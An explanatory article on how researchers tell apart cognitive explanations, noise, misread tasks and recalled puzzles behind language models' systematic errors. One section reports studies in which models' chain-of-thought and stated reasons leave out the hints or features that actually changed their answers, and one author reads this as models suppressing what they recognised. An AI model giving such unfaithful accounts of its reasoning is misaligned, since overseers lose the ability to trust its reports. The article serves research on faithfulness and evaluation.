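# How to tell which cognitive explanation fits a language model's systematic errors

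## What counts as a cognitive explanation of a model's error?

A cognitive explanation of a language model's error attributes it to how the model selects, represents or combines information to reach its answer. The errors in question are systematic, meaning they lean consistently in one direction. For instance, a model's forecasts may be too high after good news, or its stated confidence may exceed its accuracy. The approach comes from psychologists and economists, who have studied errors of this kind in people for decades and have names for their possible causes. Several cognitive explanations often fit the same error equally well, so researchers need ways to tell them apart.

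### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through many layers that mix in information from the earlier text, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

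Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network's billions of parameters to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests. In instruction tuning, they train the same network on requests paired with suitable responses, and they often add a stage that rewards the answers human raters prefer. They also train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before the final answer. The model generates these steps token by token, as it does all its other text.

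Language models choose tokens partly at random, so some wrong answers are scatter, which falls on either side of the truth over many runs. A bias is an error that leans consistently in one direction, measured against a stated correct answer or rational benchmark. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) contains an extreme case. The decision model Jev had to judge whether it was more probable that a person held a certain job, or that the person held that job and also belonged to an activist group. The second cannot be more probable, because everyone who fits it also fits the first. Jev chose correctly all 500 times on the original wording and wrongly all 500 times on an edited wording. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the average probability on the correct one (from about 94% to 87% with the original wording) but never changed the choice. Scatter is not a plausible explanation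 for 500 identical errors, but the reversal between wordings suggests that a bias depends on the prompt as well as the model, and that one wording is a poor basis for a claim about the model in general.

Biases are common in language models. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases familiar from psychology. They wrote 220 scenario templates with psychologists, filled in each one 25 different ways, and phrased each result at five levels of detail, which made 27,500 prompts. They then calculated the share of the 2,887,500 responses that matched the answer each bias predicts. Model averages ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, appeared in only 10 to 13% of answers, depending on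 how detailed the prompt was, while judgement by stereotype appeared in roughly 50 to 60%. In one stereotype prompt, models had to choose who was more likely to be a photographer: casually dressed Benjamin, formally dressed James, or either. Gemma 2-9B picked Benjamin after stating that clothing has no definitive link to profession.

The rates for the weakest models probably mix bias with noise, because a model that picks at random among three options will choose the biased one a third of the time. The models behind these rates also date from 2024 and early 2025, and more recent results differ. Across the seven models in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), only anchoring, the pull of a number mentioned earlier, moved answers in the human direction. The other biases ran the opposite way in every model, with a single exception. These reversed biases are still systematic, but the usual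 account of the human error cannot explain them.

### Four explanations from human research

Limited attention means giving some relevant information too little weight, or none. For example, a tenant might compare two flats by rent and overlook the service charge. In the 1950s the psychologist Colin Cherry played listeners a different message in each ear, and found that people who repeated one message aloud could report almost nothing of what the other was about. Economists later used the same idea to explain why shoppers underreact to taxes that aren't included on the price tag. "Attention" is also the name of the language model component that moves information between tokens, but limited attention in the psychological sense is a claim about how much a piece of information affects the answer, whichever component is responsible.

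Extrapolation means expecting recent changes to continue more than the data justify. For example, an investor might see a share rise for three months and, for that reason alone, expect it to rise again in the fourth. Economists know extrapolation mainly from surveys of investors, who tend to expect the highest returns just after the market has gone up.

Overconfidence means being more certain of one's own answer or forecast than its accuracy warrants. For example, a student who is 90% sure of every answer and gets 70% of them right is overconfident. Psychologists began to measure overconfidence systematically in the 1970s, with quizzes that asked people how confident they were in each answer. The result depends on how they ask. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a long-standing critic of research on biases, reports in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996) that overconfidence disappeared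 when his group asked people how many of their answers were right instead of how sure they were of each one.

Finally, representativeness means judging how likely something is by how typical it seems of a category or of recent news. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the idea in the early 1970s, and their best-known demonstration is the Linda problem of 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and cares about social justice. Participants are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) reports that 85% chose the second description, a choice that breaks the same rule of probability as Jev's 500 errors. On Kahneman and Tversky's account, people judge how well Linda fits their picture of a feminist and report that as a probability.

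### One wrong answer, several possible processes

That account has rivals. *Meaningless is better* (2024) mentions that people may instead misunderstand "and", or may average the two probabilities. Someone who gives "bank teller" a 10% chance and "feminist" an 80% chance, and wrongly averages them, gets 45% for the pair and so ranks it above "bank teller" alone. The averaging itself need not involve any comparison with a stereotype. On misunderstanding, Gigerenzer cites studies in which some 20 to 50% of participants seemed to take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. On that reading, the popular answer breaks no rule of probability. He also points out that the share of people who make the error falls from about 85% to 20% or less when the question asks for frequencies, that is, how many out of a number of women like Linda fit each description. A good explanation should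 predict that drop, which the word "representativeness" alone does not do.

Gigerenzer objects that such words are labels presented as explanations. *Surrogates for Theory*, an essay from the Association for Psychological Science, argues that "no theory should predict both a phenomenon and its contrary" and uses representativeness as an example of an explanation that does. After a run of reds at roulette, gamblers expect red to become less likely, and psychologists attribute this to representativeness because a mixed sequence looks more like chance. After a basketball player makes several shots in a row, spectators expect another success, and psychologists attribute this to representativeness too, because another hit resembles the earlier ones.

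A label for a language model's error can also be mistaken for an explanation. Suppose a prompt lists a company's sales, which have hovered around 100 for years, with every jump fading within a few months. The latest figure is 110. The record justifies a forecast of about 105, but the model answers 115. It may have projected the rise forward (extrapolation) or given no weight to the older figures, which show that jumps fade (limited attention). It may have judged the company by its resemblance to a typical growth firm in a business story (representativeness), or been too certain of its first reading of the good quarter and discounted the evidence against it (overconfidence). Calling the answer "extrapolation" because it is too high only renames the error. The label starts to explain the error once it yields a further prediction. If the older figures carried no weight, a reminder of them just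 before the question should lower the forecast, but if the model took them into account and projected the rise anyway, the reminder should have little effect.

### The problem, the procedure and the hardware

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation, which help identify the kind that is missing here. The computational level describes the problem an information-processing system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. One of Marr's examples was the cash register. It solves the problem of addition, so the order of the items doesn't affect the total. Its procedure might use decimal or binary digits, and its hardware might be gears or a chip, so two registers can always print the same totals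 even if their procedures and hardware are different.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models, with artificial neurons and circuits in place of brain cells. Its example at the computational level is a pattern of errors in GPT-4, a 2023 model. Asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. It decoded a simple cipher correctly in 51% of cases when the hidden message was a likely sentence, and in 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues had predicted this pattern from the training objective alone. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is common text, even when frequency is irrelevant to the task.

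This explanation is good, and it made a prediction that could have failed, but it doesn't specify the procedure GPT-4 used. GPT-4 may have counted to 29 and slipped towards the more common number at the last step, or it may never have counted at all. Limited attention, extrapolation, overconfidence and representativeness are meant to describe that procedure, at Marr's algorithmic level. Keller and Eisenmann observe that engineers understand the chips completely, know every matrix multiplication in the code, and wrote the training objective themselves. But engineers don't know the algorithmic level between the objective and the hardware and code.

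### The dispute over human terms

Researchers disagree about whether words from human psychology belong at that level. The practical argument for using them is that they help researchers decide where to look. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that human biases are structured departures from rationality, so psychologists already have ways to elicit, measure and compare them. The same tests are useful for probing a model whether or not it thinks like a person. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues, more philosophically, that the strange failures often cited as evidence against real cognition in models can't by themselves disprove it, because humans fail strangely too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, for example, many people answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's, and models show a clear parallel.

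On the other side, *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark for biases in language models, uses "cognitive bias" only to mean behaviour that functionally resembles human bias. It attributes the behaviour to statistical correlations in training data and holds that these differ fundamentally from human heuristics, which evolution and scarce resources shaped. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) make a more practical objection. Two systems can produce the same outputs by different computations, so a behavioural match doesn't identify the mechanism. A model can even match people well on average but fail in the conditions that experimenters designed to distinguish between theories. They want researchers to give those conditions the most weight and to treat a match as the start of an investigation.

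In *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, Tang and Kejriwal (2024) reviewed studies of models up to GPT-4 and found at least thirteen human-like biases and heuristics, but also seven human tendencies that the models lacked. If models had simply learned human procedures from human text, we would expect them to share more of these tendencies.

The claim in *CogBias* that the mechanisms differ fundamentally is also a claim about process, and it needs the same sort of evidence, because a different origin does not guarantee a different procedure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite mistakes. Anthropomorphism is reading human traits into outputs too readily, and anthropodenial, a term from the primatologist Frans de Waal, is dismissing a capacity because it doesn't look human. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024)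 describes a hypothetical model that has learned a general method of addition unlike the one people use. That model can still add, and likewise a model's bias is just as real when its cause is unlike the human one, though the human explanation will then be wrong.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review evidence that models form internal representations with several of the properties of human concepts. They also find that models use crude shortcuts alongside general rules. If that holds for biases, two processes may contribute to the same wrong number, and more than one explanation may be partly right. So it seems reasonable to use terms from human psychology as hypotheses about a model's procedure, provided each hypothesis leads to a prediction that its rivals don't share.

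### Why the model's own reasons do not settle it

The reasons a model gives for its answer, whether on request or in its chain of thought, are more output from the same network and need not describe the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example. Researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the sum 36 + 59 and found that part of it resembled a lookup table, with an entry for "something near 36 plus something near 60". When asked how it got the result, the model described the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

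Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they lead to the answer. Researchers usually test this by planting a cue in the prompt, checking whether it changes the answer, and then looking for it in the written reasoning. Barez and colleagues report that in the classic version, from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and cues of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The chains of thought never mentioned the arrangement and instead contained detailed arguments for whichever answer the model had selected.

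Later models do better, though by widely varying amounts. In a 2025 experiment that planted hints at the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, adding six kinds of hint to 498 exam questions. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rate across all models was only 35.5% for one kind of hint and 53.9% for hints that appealed to a wish to please the user. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models suppress what they have recognised, but the gap may only reflect how short final answers are.

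These percentages are less certain than they look. Young applied three methods of deciding what counts as an acknowledgement to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the test can mislead in both directions, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and can mention the hint in a final check even though the hint had no influence. Forcing a mention also had little effect in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, where an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering slightly reduced anchoring in five of seven models, but the reduction fell just short of statistical significance.

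The problem also occurs without planted hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automatic search for factors that shift a model's decisions but never appear among its stated reasons. Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), the search found gender, race, the applicant's fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing.

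Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether a language model has inside knowledge of its own workings that training can bring out. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, each on data about itself and on data about the other. A model with privileged access to its own workings should predict itself better than an outsider trained on the same data, but neither model did.

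Changing the prompt and observing the effect worked better in the same research. Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function that takes two numbers, named "max" and "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, typically as 2 to 9. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", the error dropped to 1 response in 30. The names clearly caused the error, but it is less clear how. The model may have given too little weight to the arithmetic in the function's body, which would be limited attention. Or the function may have looked so typical of code that picks a number between a minimum and a maximum that the model described what such code usually does, which would be representativeness.

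Once researchers know the cue, they use three kinds of evidence to identify the process. Behavioural probes are prompt experiments like the renaming, but designed so that rival explanations predict different answers. With fitted models, researchers write each explanation as a formula with adjustable parameters and compare how well the formulas reproduce a large set of answers. With internal measurements, they record the numbers the network computes while it processes a prompt, and in some experiments they also alter those numbers to see whether the answer changes. Internal measurements require access to the network, so outside researchers can use only the first two kinds of evidence for many of the leading commercial models.

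## Is the error a bias at all, or a misread task, a remembered puzzle or noise?

The explanations so far all assume that the model attempted the intended task and worked out an answer. Sometimes a model instead answers a similar question or repeats the published answer to a famous puzzle. It may also make random errors, which under some conditions shift the average answer in one direction. In a table of results, any of these can look like limited attention or representativeness. They are usually easier to test for than a cognitive explanation, so it makes sense to rule them out first.

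### Misread tasks

The n-back task is a common test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Participants see letters one at a time and say whether each one matches the letter n steps earlier. In 2-back, for example, the correct answer at the third letter of the sequence k, t, k is "identical". In 2024 Dongyu Gong and colleagues gave the task to GPT-3.5, and its performance fell sharply between 1-back and 3-back. They concluded that the model has a working memory limit of about three items, similar to the human limit.

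In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) suspected that weak models had not understood the task. They reused the materials of Gong and colleagues, 50 sequences of 24 letters, each with exactly 8 matches. A model that always answered "different" would be right two-thirds of the time, so the share of correct verdicts is weak evidence that a model understood the task. Hu and Lewis therefore also had the models name the letter they were comparing ("k and t are different") and scored that letter. Each test began with a complete worked sequence as a demonstration.

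At 1-back, all eight models named the right letter essentially every time. Four smaller models named it in only 9 to 15% of cases at 2-back and 8 to 22% at 3-back. Gemma 2 27B scored 57% and 36%, and GPT-3.5 scored 51% and 43%. The two largest models did far better, with Qwen 2 72B scoring 81% and 84% and Llama 3.1 70B scoring 99% and 93%.

Hu and Lewis then scored the same answers against other versions of the task. Under 2-back instructions, Qwen 1.5 14B, the weakest model, did 1-back nearly perfectly, naming the letter one step back almost every time from the start of the sequence to the end. They also compared the probabilities the model assigned to ready-made answers for each version, and the 1-back answers scored highest even after the demonstration. In another test, they used sequences of only four letters and corrected the model after each attempt. It never got two in a row right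 in ten attempts. Four letters put very little strain on memory, so a memory limit is a poor explanation for this failure.

Gemma 2 27B, one of the middling models, began with 2-back, but about halfway through the sequence its answers fitted 1-back more often. To test whether the model's own mistakes caused this shift, Hu and Lewis inserted 1-back answers into the record of its earlier replies. The more they inserted, the more the model continued with 1-back, whereas inserting correct answers had a much weaker effect. So an early mistake can spread because the model continues the pattern in its own transcript. Hu and Lewis also place GPT-3.5 in this middle group, although they did the closer analysis on Gemma.

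Llama 3.1 70B's results support only part of the memory explanation. The model named the right letter 75.25% of the time at 8-back, 66.08% at 9-back and 57.1% at 10-back. When the prompt first worked through examples of every easier version, these figures rose to 79.83%, 80.17% and 71.67%. Accuracy declines as n grows, and misreading can't explain all of the decline, because up to 9-back the model rated answers to the correct version above answers to any other. The model therefore seems to have some difficulty retrieving distant letters. But this difficulty sets in well beyond three items, and a fixed capacity is hard to reconcile with the gains of more than 14 percentage points that extra examples produced at 9-back and 10-back. All the letters stay in the prompt, so the difficulty must lie in finding the right one.

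These models date from 2024 and earlier, but newer ones also sometimes answer a different question from the one asked. In one item from *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), technicians had charged 300 batteries from two production lines, some slowly and some fast. The question was how likely a battery picked at random would be to keep most of its capacity if it were charged slowly, whichever line it came from. The correct answer is 60.5%. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67.35%, the success rate among the batteries that the technicians had charged slowly (132 out of 196). The two figures differ because the technicians had mostly used slow charging on one of the lines. GLM 5.3 made the same substitution for fast charging and answered 37.5% instead of 27.5%.

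When Potash asked for each input to the correct calculation separately, both models gave the right figure. Both also answered the other half of the same item correctly, so they could do the task and made one mistake. If the wrong answer had not exactly matched the answer to the other question, the seven-point error could have been attributed to almost any bias.

### Remembered puzzles

Most people break the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), in the Linda problem. The description of Linda and the correct answer have appeared in so many textbooks and articles since 1983 that they are almost certainly in the training data of large models. A model can therefore answer "bank teller" because that answer was in its training data, and then fail on another problem of the same form. It could also reproduce the human error, since the same texts report what most people choose.

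Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tested for this by changing a problem's surface details but not its logic. They call it token bias when such a change shifts a model's answers in a predictable direction. They generated hundreds of new conjunction problems and gave each model every problem before and after the change. Pairs with two right or two wrong answers give no information about the change's effect. If the change makes no difference, the remaining pairs should split about evenly between "right only before" and "right only after". The McNemar test measures the departure from an even split by dividing the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum.

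In one experiment, each of 500 problems followed a single worked example, either the original Linda problem or a similar one about a man called Bob. GPT-4 Turbo got 110 problems right only after Linda and 13 right only after Bob, which gives a McNemar score of (110 − 13)/√123, or about 8.7. Chance rarely produces a score above 2. For Llama 3 70B the counts were 253 and 18. The difference was significant in 16 of 18 combinations of model and prompt format. GPT-4o was one of the two exceptions, with counts of 14 and 18, but it also did significantly worse after Bob when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

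Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the name "Linda", but they changed more than the name. Bob is an environmentalist who volunteers at park clean-ups, and his longer option comes first, whereas Linda's comes second. By their description, four of the five types of test problem put the shorter option first. A model that merely copied the position of the right answer from the example would therefore do well after Linda and badly after Bob, without remembering either. The experiment shows that models relied on something other than the rule, but it doesn't show that they relied on a memory of Linda.

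Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues bears more directly on representativeness. In one of the stories behind these problems, Michelle is very hungry and finds her refrigerator empty. The options are that she buys food at the grocery store, or that she does so because she found nothing to eat at home. The second option adds a condition, so it can't be more probable than the first. The experiment compared 400 problems in which the added detail fitted the story with versions in which it was irrelevant. Without any examples in the prompt, GPT-4o got 360 of the 400 right only when the detail was irrelevant, and 5 right only when it fitted. It was therefore wrong on at least 90% of the problems with a fitting detail.

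They count this as token bias too, but representativeness also predicts it, because a fitting detail makes the longer option more typical of the story. Remembering the puzzle would, if anything, have the opposite effect, since the problems with a fitting detail are the ones that resemble Linda's. Misreading may also play a part. With one worked example in the prompt, the 360 fell to 33, and with three it fell to 1, so GPT-4o could follow the rule once the prompt showed what sort of problem it was. Telling models outright that they faced a Linda problem also improved their results significantly.

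Famous names can also cause errors, but in a different way. One problem in a set of 100 asked which was more likely: that Taylor Swift's first show on a future tour would be a flop, or that it would be a flop but the tour would still sell over a million tickets. Replacing the famous name with an unknown one ("Lauren") helped GPT-4 Turbo, which got 21 problems right only with the unknown name and 5 only with the famous one. For GPT-3.5, the effect was significant in only one of six prompt formats. A model's knowledge of the world makes the added detail in these problems more plausible, so it is hard to separate recall of facts from judgement by typicality.

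Jev's reversal between the original conjunction problem and the edited one may be a newer case of a remembered puzzle. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* reports that Jev gave the correct answer an average probability of less than 3% on the edited version, so its errors there were not close calls. But the comparison used only two wordings, so it can't show which part of the edit caused the reversal.

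Recall also complicates comparisons between older and newer models. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 classic questions to 12 models, 100 times each, and classed every answer as rational, human-like or neither. Ten questions were about beliefs, such as estimating a probability from evidence, and six were about preferences. In one preference question, participants receive $1,000 and choose between a sure extra $500 and a 50% chance of an extra $1,000. They then imagine receiving $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both cases, yet most people choose the sure gain in the first and the gamble in the second.

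Newer and larger models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs, but less rational and more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six preference questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. Bini and colleagues conjecture that larger models are better at finding statistical truths, and that training on human feedback makes their preferences more human.

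Better recall could explain both trends. Textbooks give a correct answer to the belief questions, but for the preference questions they mostly describe what people choose. A model that remembered the textbooks better would therefore give more rational answers to the first kind and more human-like answers to the second, even if it reasoned the same way. But recall can't explain everything, because larger models were also more rational when they forecast series of numbers that no textbook contains. All twelve models are from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 period, so the trends may not extend to current models.

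### How noise can lean in one direction

Random errors in probability estimates often don't cancel out over many answers. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, imagine a person who estimates a probability by searching memory and counting the episodes in which the event happened. Each episode is marked 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the person misreads each mark with a small probability d.

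Suppose the event happened in 5 of 100 remembered episodes, and d is 0.1. On average the person correctly reads 4.5 of the five 1s, but also misreads 9.5 of the ninety-five 0s as 1s. The estimate comes to 14%, almost three times the true figure. In general, if the true probability is P, the average estimate is

(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d.

If each 0 or 1 has a 10% chance of being misread, a true 50% stays at 50%, and a true 95% becomes 86%. The misreadings are random and equally likely in both directions, but a rare event has many more 0s than 1s to misread, so average estimates shift consistently towards the middle of the scale. An experimenter could easily mistake this for excessive caution or a tendency to exaggerate rare dangers. Noise of this kind can't make average estimates too extreme, so it can't explain a model whose probabilities are too close to 0 or 100%.

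Costello and Watts found a way to test the account without knowing the true probabilities. For any two events, probability theory requires

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

On average, noise multiplies each of the four probabilities by (1 − 2d) and adds d. Two of the d's are added and two subtracted, so they cancel, leaving (1 − 2d) times the original sum, which is zero. The average of the sum therefore stays at zero even though every estimate is biased. Say Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller, 60% of being a feminist, 3% of being both and 62% of being at least one. With d = 0.1, the average estimates are 14%, 58%, 12.4% and 59.6%. All four are wrong, but 14 + 58 − 12.4 − 59.6 is still zero.

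Representativeness doesn't require this, because someone who rates "feminist bank teller" by how well it fits Linda has no reason to adjust the other three estimates to match. In two experiments with people, Costello and Watts found that the sum averaged very close to zero, and they take this as evidence against such heuristics.

Some other processes also pass this test, so it is slightly less decisive than it appears. If a person takes the simple average of the two probabilities for both "and" and "or", the sum is also zero. A second identity separates averaging from noise. P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) should be zero under probability theory, but it has two positive terms and one negative, so noise leaves an error of d. In the Linda example the result is 14 + 55.6 − 59.6, or 10 percentage points. A person who averages, and who judges "not A" consistently with "A", would be off by 50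 points. Under the noise account, an expression with three positive terms and one negative should have twice the error, because it leaves two d's.

The account can also explain some conjunction errors. Estimates vary from one occasion to the next, so when the true probabilities of "A" and "A and B" are close, the estimate for "A and B" will sometimes be higher by chance. This happens half the time if the two probabilities are equal, and that is the maximum as long as both estimates are equally noisy. The original Linda result of about 85% is far above that limit. Costello and Watts reply that experiments which ask people to bet, or which add the option "A and not B" to prevent misreading, typically find error rates of 10 to 50%. They also put the rate for questions about frequencies at 20 to 40%, higher than Gigerenzer's figure of 20% or less. Noise of this kind can't explain GPT-4o's error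 rate of at least 90%.

### What language models do on the same identities

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 on such identities. They asked for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events in 2025, half about English weather and half about politics, along with combinations such as "rainy and cold" and "rainy or cold". In all four models, as in people, the size of the error depended on how many more positive than negative terms an expression had. Larger models' results were closer to zero, but no model's probabilities were fully consistent with one another.

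That pattern also has a trivial explanation. A model that answered 50% to every question would score zero on the balanced expressions, 50 points on those with one extra positive term and 100 points on those with two. The models' answers varied both between questions and between repetitions of the same question, so this isn't the full explanation. But a strong pull towards a default answer would look much the same as noise.

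Zhu and Griffiths in fact prefer an explanation of that sort, called the Bayesian Sampler. Here a person imagines a handful of cases, say N of them, and moves the resulting proportion towards 50% because a handful is weak evidence. If a parameter β sets the strength of the pull, the average estimate for a true probability P is

(N/(N + 2β)) × P + β/(N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8P + 0.1, the same as the noise formula with d = 0.1. The noise explanation attributes the error to faulty reading and the other to a sensible correction for limited evidence, but no test based on average answers alone can distinguish them.

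Variation between repeated answers might help distinguish the Bayesian Sampler from the original version of the noise account, in which people count every memory. The Bayesian Sampler predicts the most variation for probabilities near 50% and less towards 0 and 100%, which is what Zhu and Griffiths found, while the original noise account predicts equal variation everywhere. But if people read only a sample of their memories, the noise account makes the same prediction as the Bayesian Sampler. Zhu and Griffiths accept that their data don't separate the two, and prefer the Bayesian Sampler because of a theoretical parallel between predicting the next word and Bayesian inference. Before comparing fitted formulas, researchers would need evidence that the fitting procedure can tell them apart.

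*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested a newer model, Jev, on 160 items that each belong to exactly one of three categories. The researchers asked Jev for the probability that an item belonged to a category, that it didn't, and that it belonged to one of the other two. The first two probabilities should add up to 100%, but their sum was off by 6.4 percentage points on average. The researchers also sent every request twice to measure the noise. Random variation between the repeats would produce a miss of only about 1.3 points, so most of the incoherence is systematic.

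Li and colleagues did not fit the noise account to these answers, but their averages allow a rough check. Jev's probabilities for the three categories added up to 114% instead of 100%. Under the noise account, the excess equals the noise rate d, so d = 0.14. The account predicts an average of 62% for questions of the form "is it Y or Z?", and Jev's average was 62.4%. It also predicts 62% for "is it not X?", which describes the same event, but Jev's average was 67.4%. With d = 0.14, no average estimate could lie below 14% or above 86%, yet many of Jev's answers were within ten points of 0 or 100%. A single noise rate therefore matches some of the averages closely but doesn't explain the effect of wording or the spread of the answers.

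Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B and obtained its probabilities in two ways. When they calculated them from the scores for "yes" and "no" as the next token, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, and the two probabilities added up to about 74% on average. When they asked the model to write out its probabilities for the same questions, the average total was about 105%, so the error reversed direction. The model's apparent lean towards "no" therefore depended on the method of measurement. Results also differ between models. Li and colleagues mention a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 kept such pairs almost perfectly complementary.

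A mild form of the effect appears even when models assign numbers to probability words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models' numbers for opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely" did not add up to exactly 100, but they came closer to 100 than people's did.

### Separating noise from persistent error

Potash's study has the most useful method here because it separates instability from incoherence in current models. Each item gives the model some records and asks about an event that depends on something unstated. In one item, newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from a newspaper's record whether it is careful. The probability that the plant closes is 11.4% if a certain newspaper is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. Since the probability that it is careful is 25.8%, the weighted average is 30.7%, which is the correct overall probability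 that the plant closes. Potash asked the model for each of these four probabilities in a separate conversation, then measured the gap between its direct answer for the overall probability and the weighted average calculated from its other three answers.

The gap is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For probabilities near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. For a subset of items, Potash phrased every question in three ways ("What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that"). Gaps of +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 across the three wordings suggest an unstable answer, while three gaps of about +0.3 suggest inconsistent beliefs. Potash averaged the three gaps for each item, squared the result, and averaged these squares over all items. He then subtracted a third of the variance between wordings, because averaging three wordings leaves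 that much noise. The square root of the remainder is the persistent gap.

| Model | Average gap | Variation between wordings | Persistent gap | Shared lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | +0.08 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | −0.11 |
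| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | +0.14 |

GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's persistent gap is within the margin of error of zero. Averaging over several wordings would therefore remove most of GLM's incoherence, while Gemini's would remain. Gemini, DeepSeek and Haiku have statistically clear persistent gaps, as does GPT-6.1 Sol, though its gap is much smaller. The estimates rest on 83 cases per model and have wide margins of error. Grok's estimate is 0.21, for example, but its true gap could still be zero.

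The last column matters most for cognitive explanations. A persistent error is a bias only if it tends in one direction across items, and in most of these models it was upward on some items and downward on others. Where errors did tend in one direction, that direction differed between models. For example, on some items about a claim made up of several parts, as in the Linda problem, Haiku and DeepSeek rated the whole claim too high relative to its parts, as people do, but Gemini rated it too low. An explanation that predicts the human direction for language models in general would therefore be wrong about Gemini.

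When the three wordings of a question led a model to reason for different lengths of time, the longer reasoning was not clearly more or less coherent.

### Practical controls

The most basic control is to reword each question in several ways, then check whether the error exceeds the variation between paraphrases and keeps its direction. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Jev's answers differed by 6 points on average between two descriptions of the same event ("not X" and "Y or Z"), about as much as the incoherence they wanted to measure. The experiment included no ordinary paraphrases for comparison, so part of what looks like a failure of logic may be sensitivity to wording.

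Sending the identical prompt many times shows only how much of the error comes from the random choice of tokens. A model can still make the same mistake 500 times because of one phrase in the prompt, as Jev did. Researchers also need to decide whether to ask related questions in one conversation or in separate ones. Separate conversations test whether a model's answers fit a single set of beliefs, while a single conversation tests only whether the model stays consistent with what it has already written (*From Prompts to Posteriors*, 2026). Li and colleagues found the same incoherence in Jev's answers whether they asked the ten questions about an item separately or in one request.

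Newly written items make it less likely that a model is recalling the answer. Jiang and colleagues generated theirs from lists of occupations, stories and symptoms, and Potash invented names for people, firms and places so that models couldn't answer from memory. The Bob example shows why it is best to change one feature at a time. If the name, the story and the order of the options all change at once, a drop in accuracy could come from any of them. It also helps to include versions in which the usual error is the correct answer, because a model that has only learned to avoid the tempting option will get them wrong.

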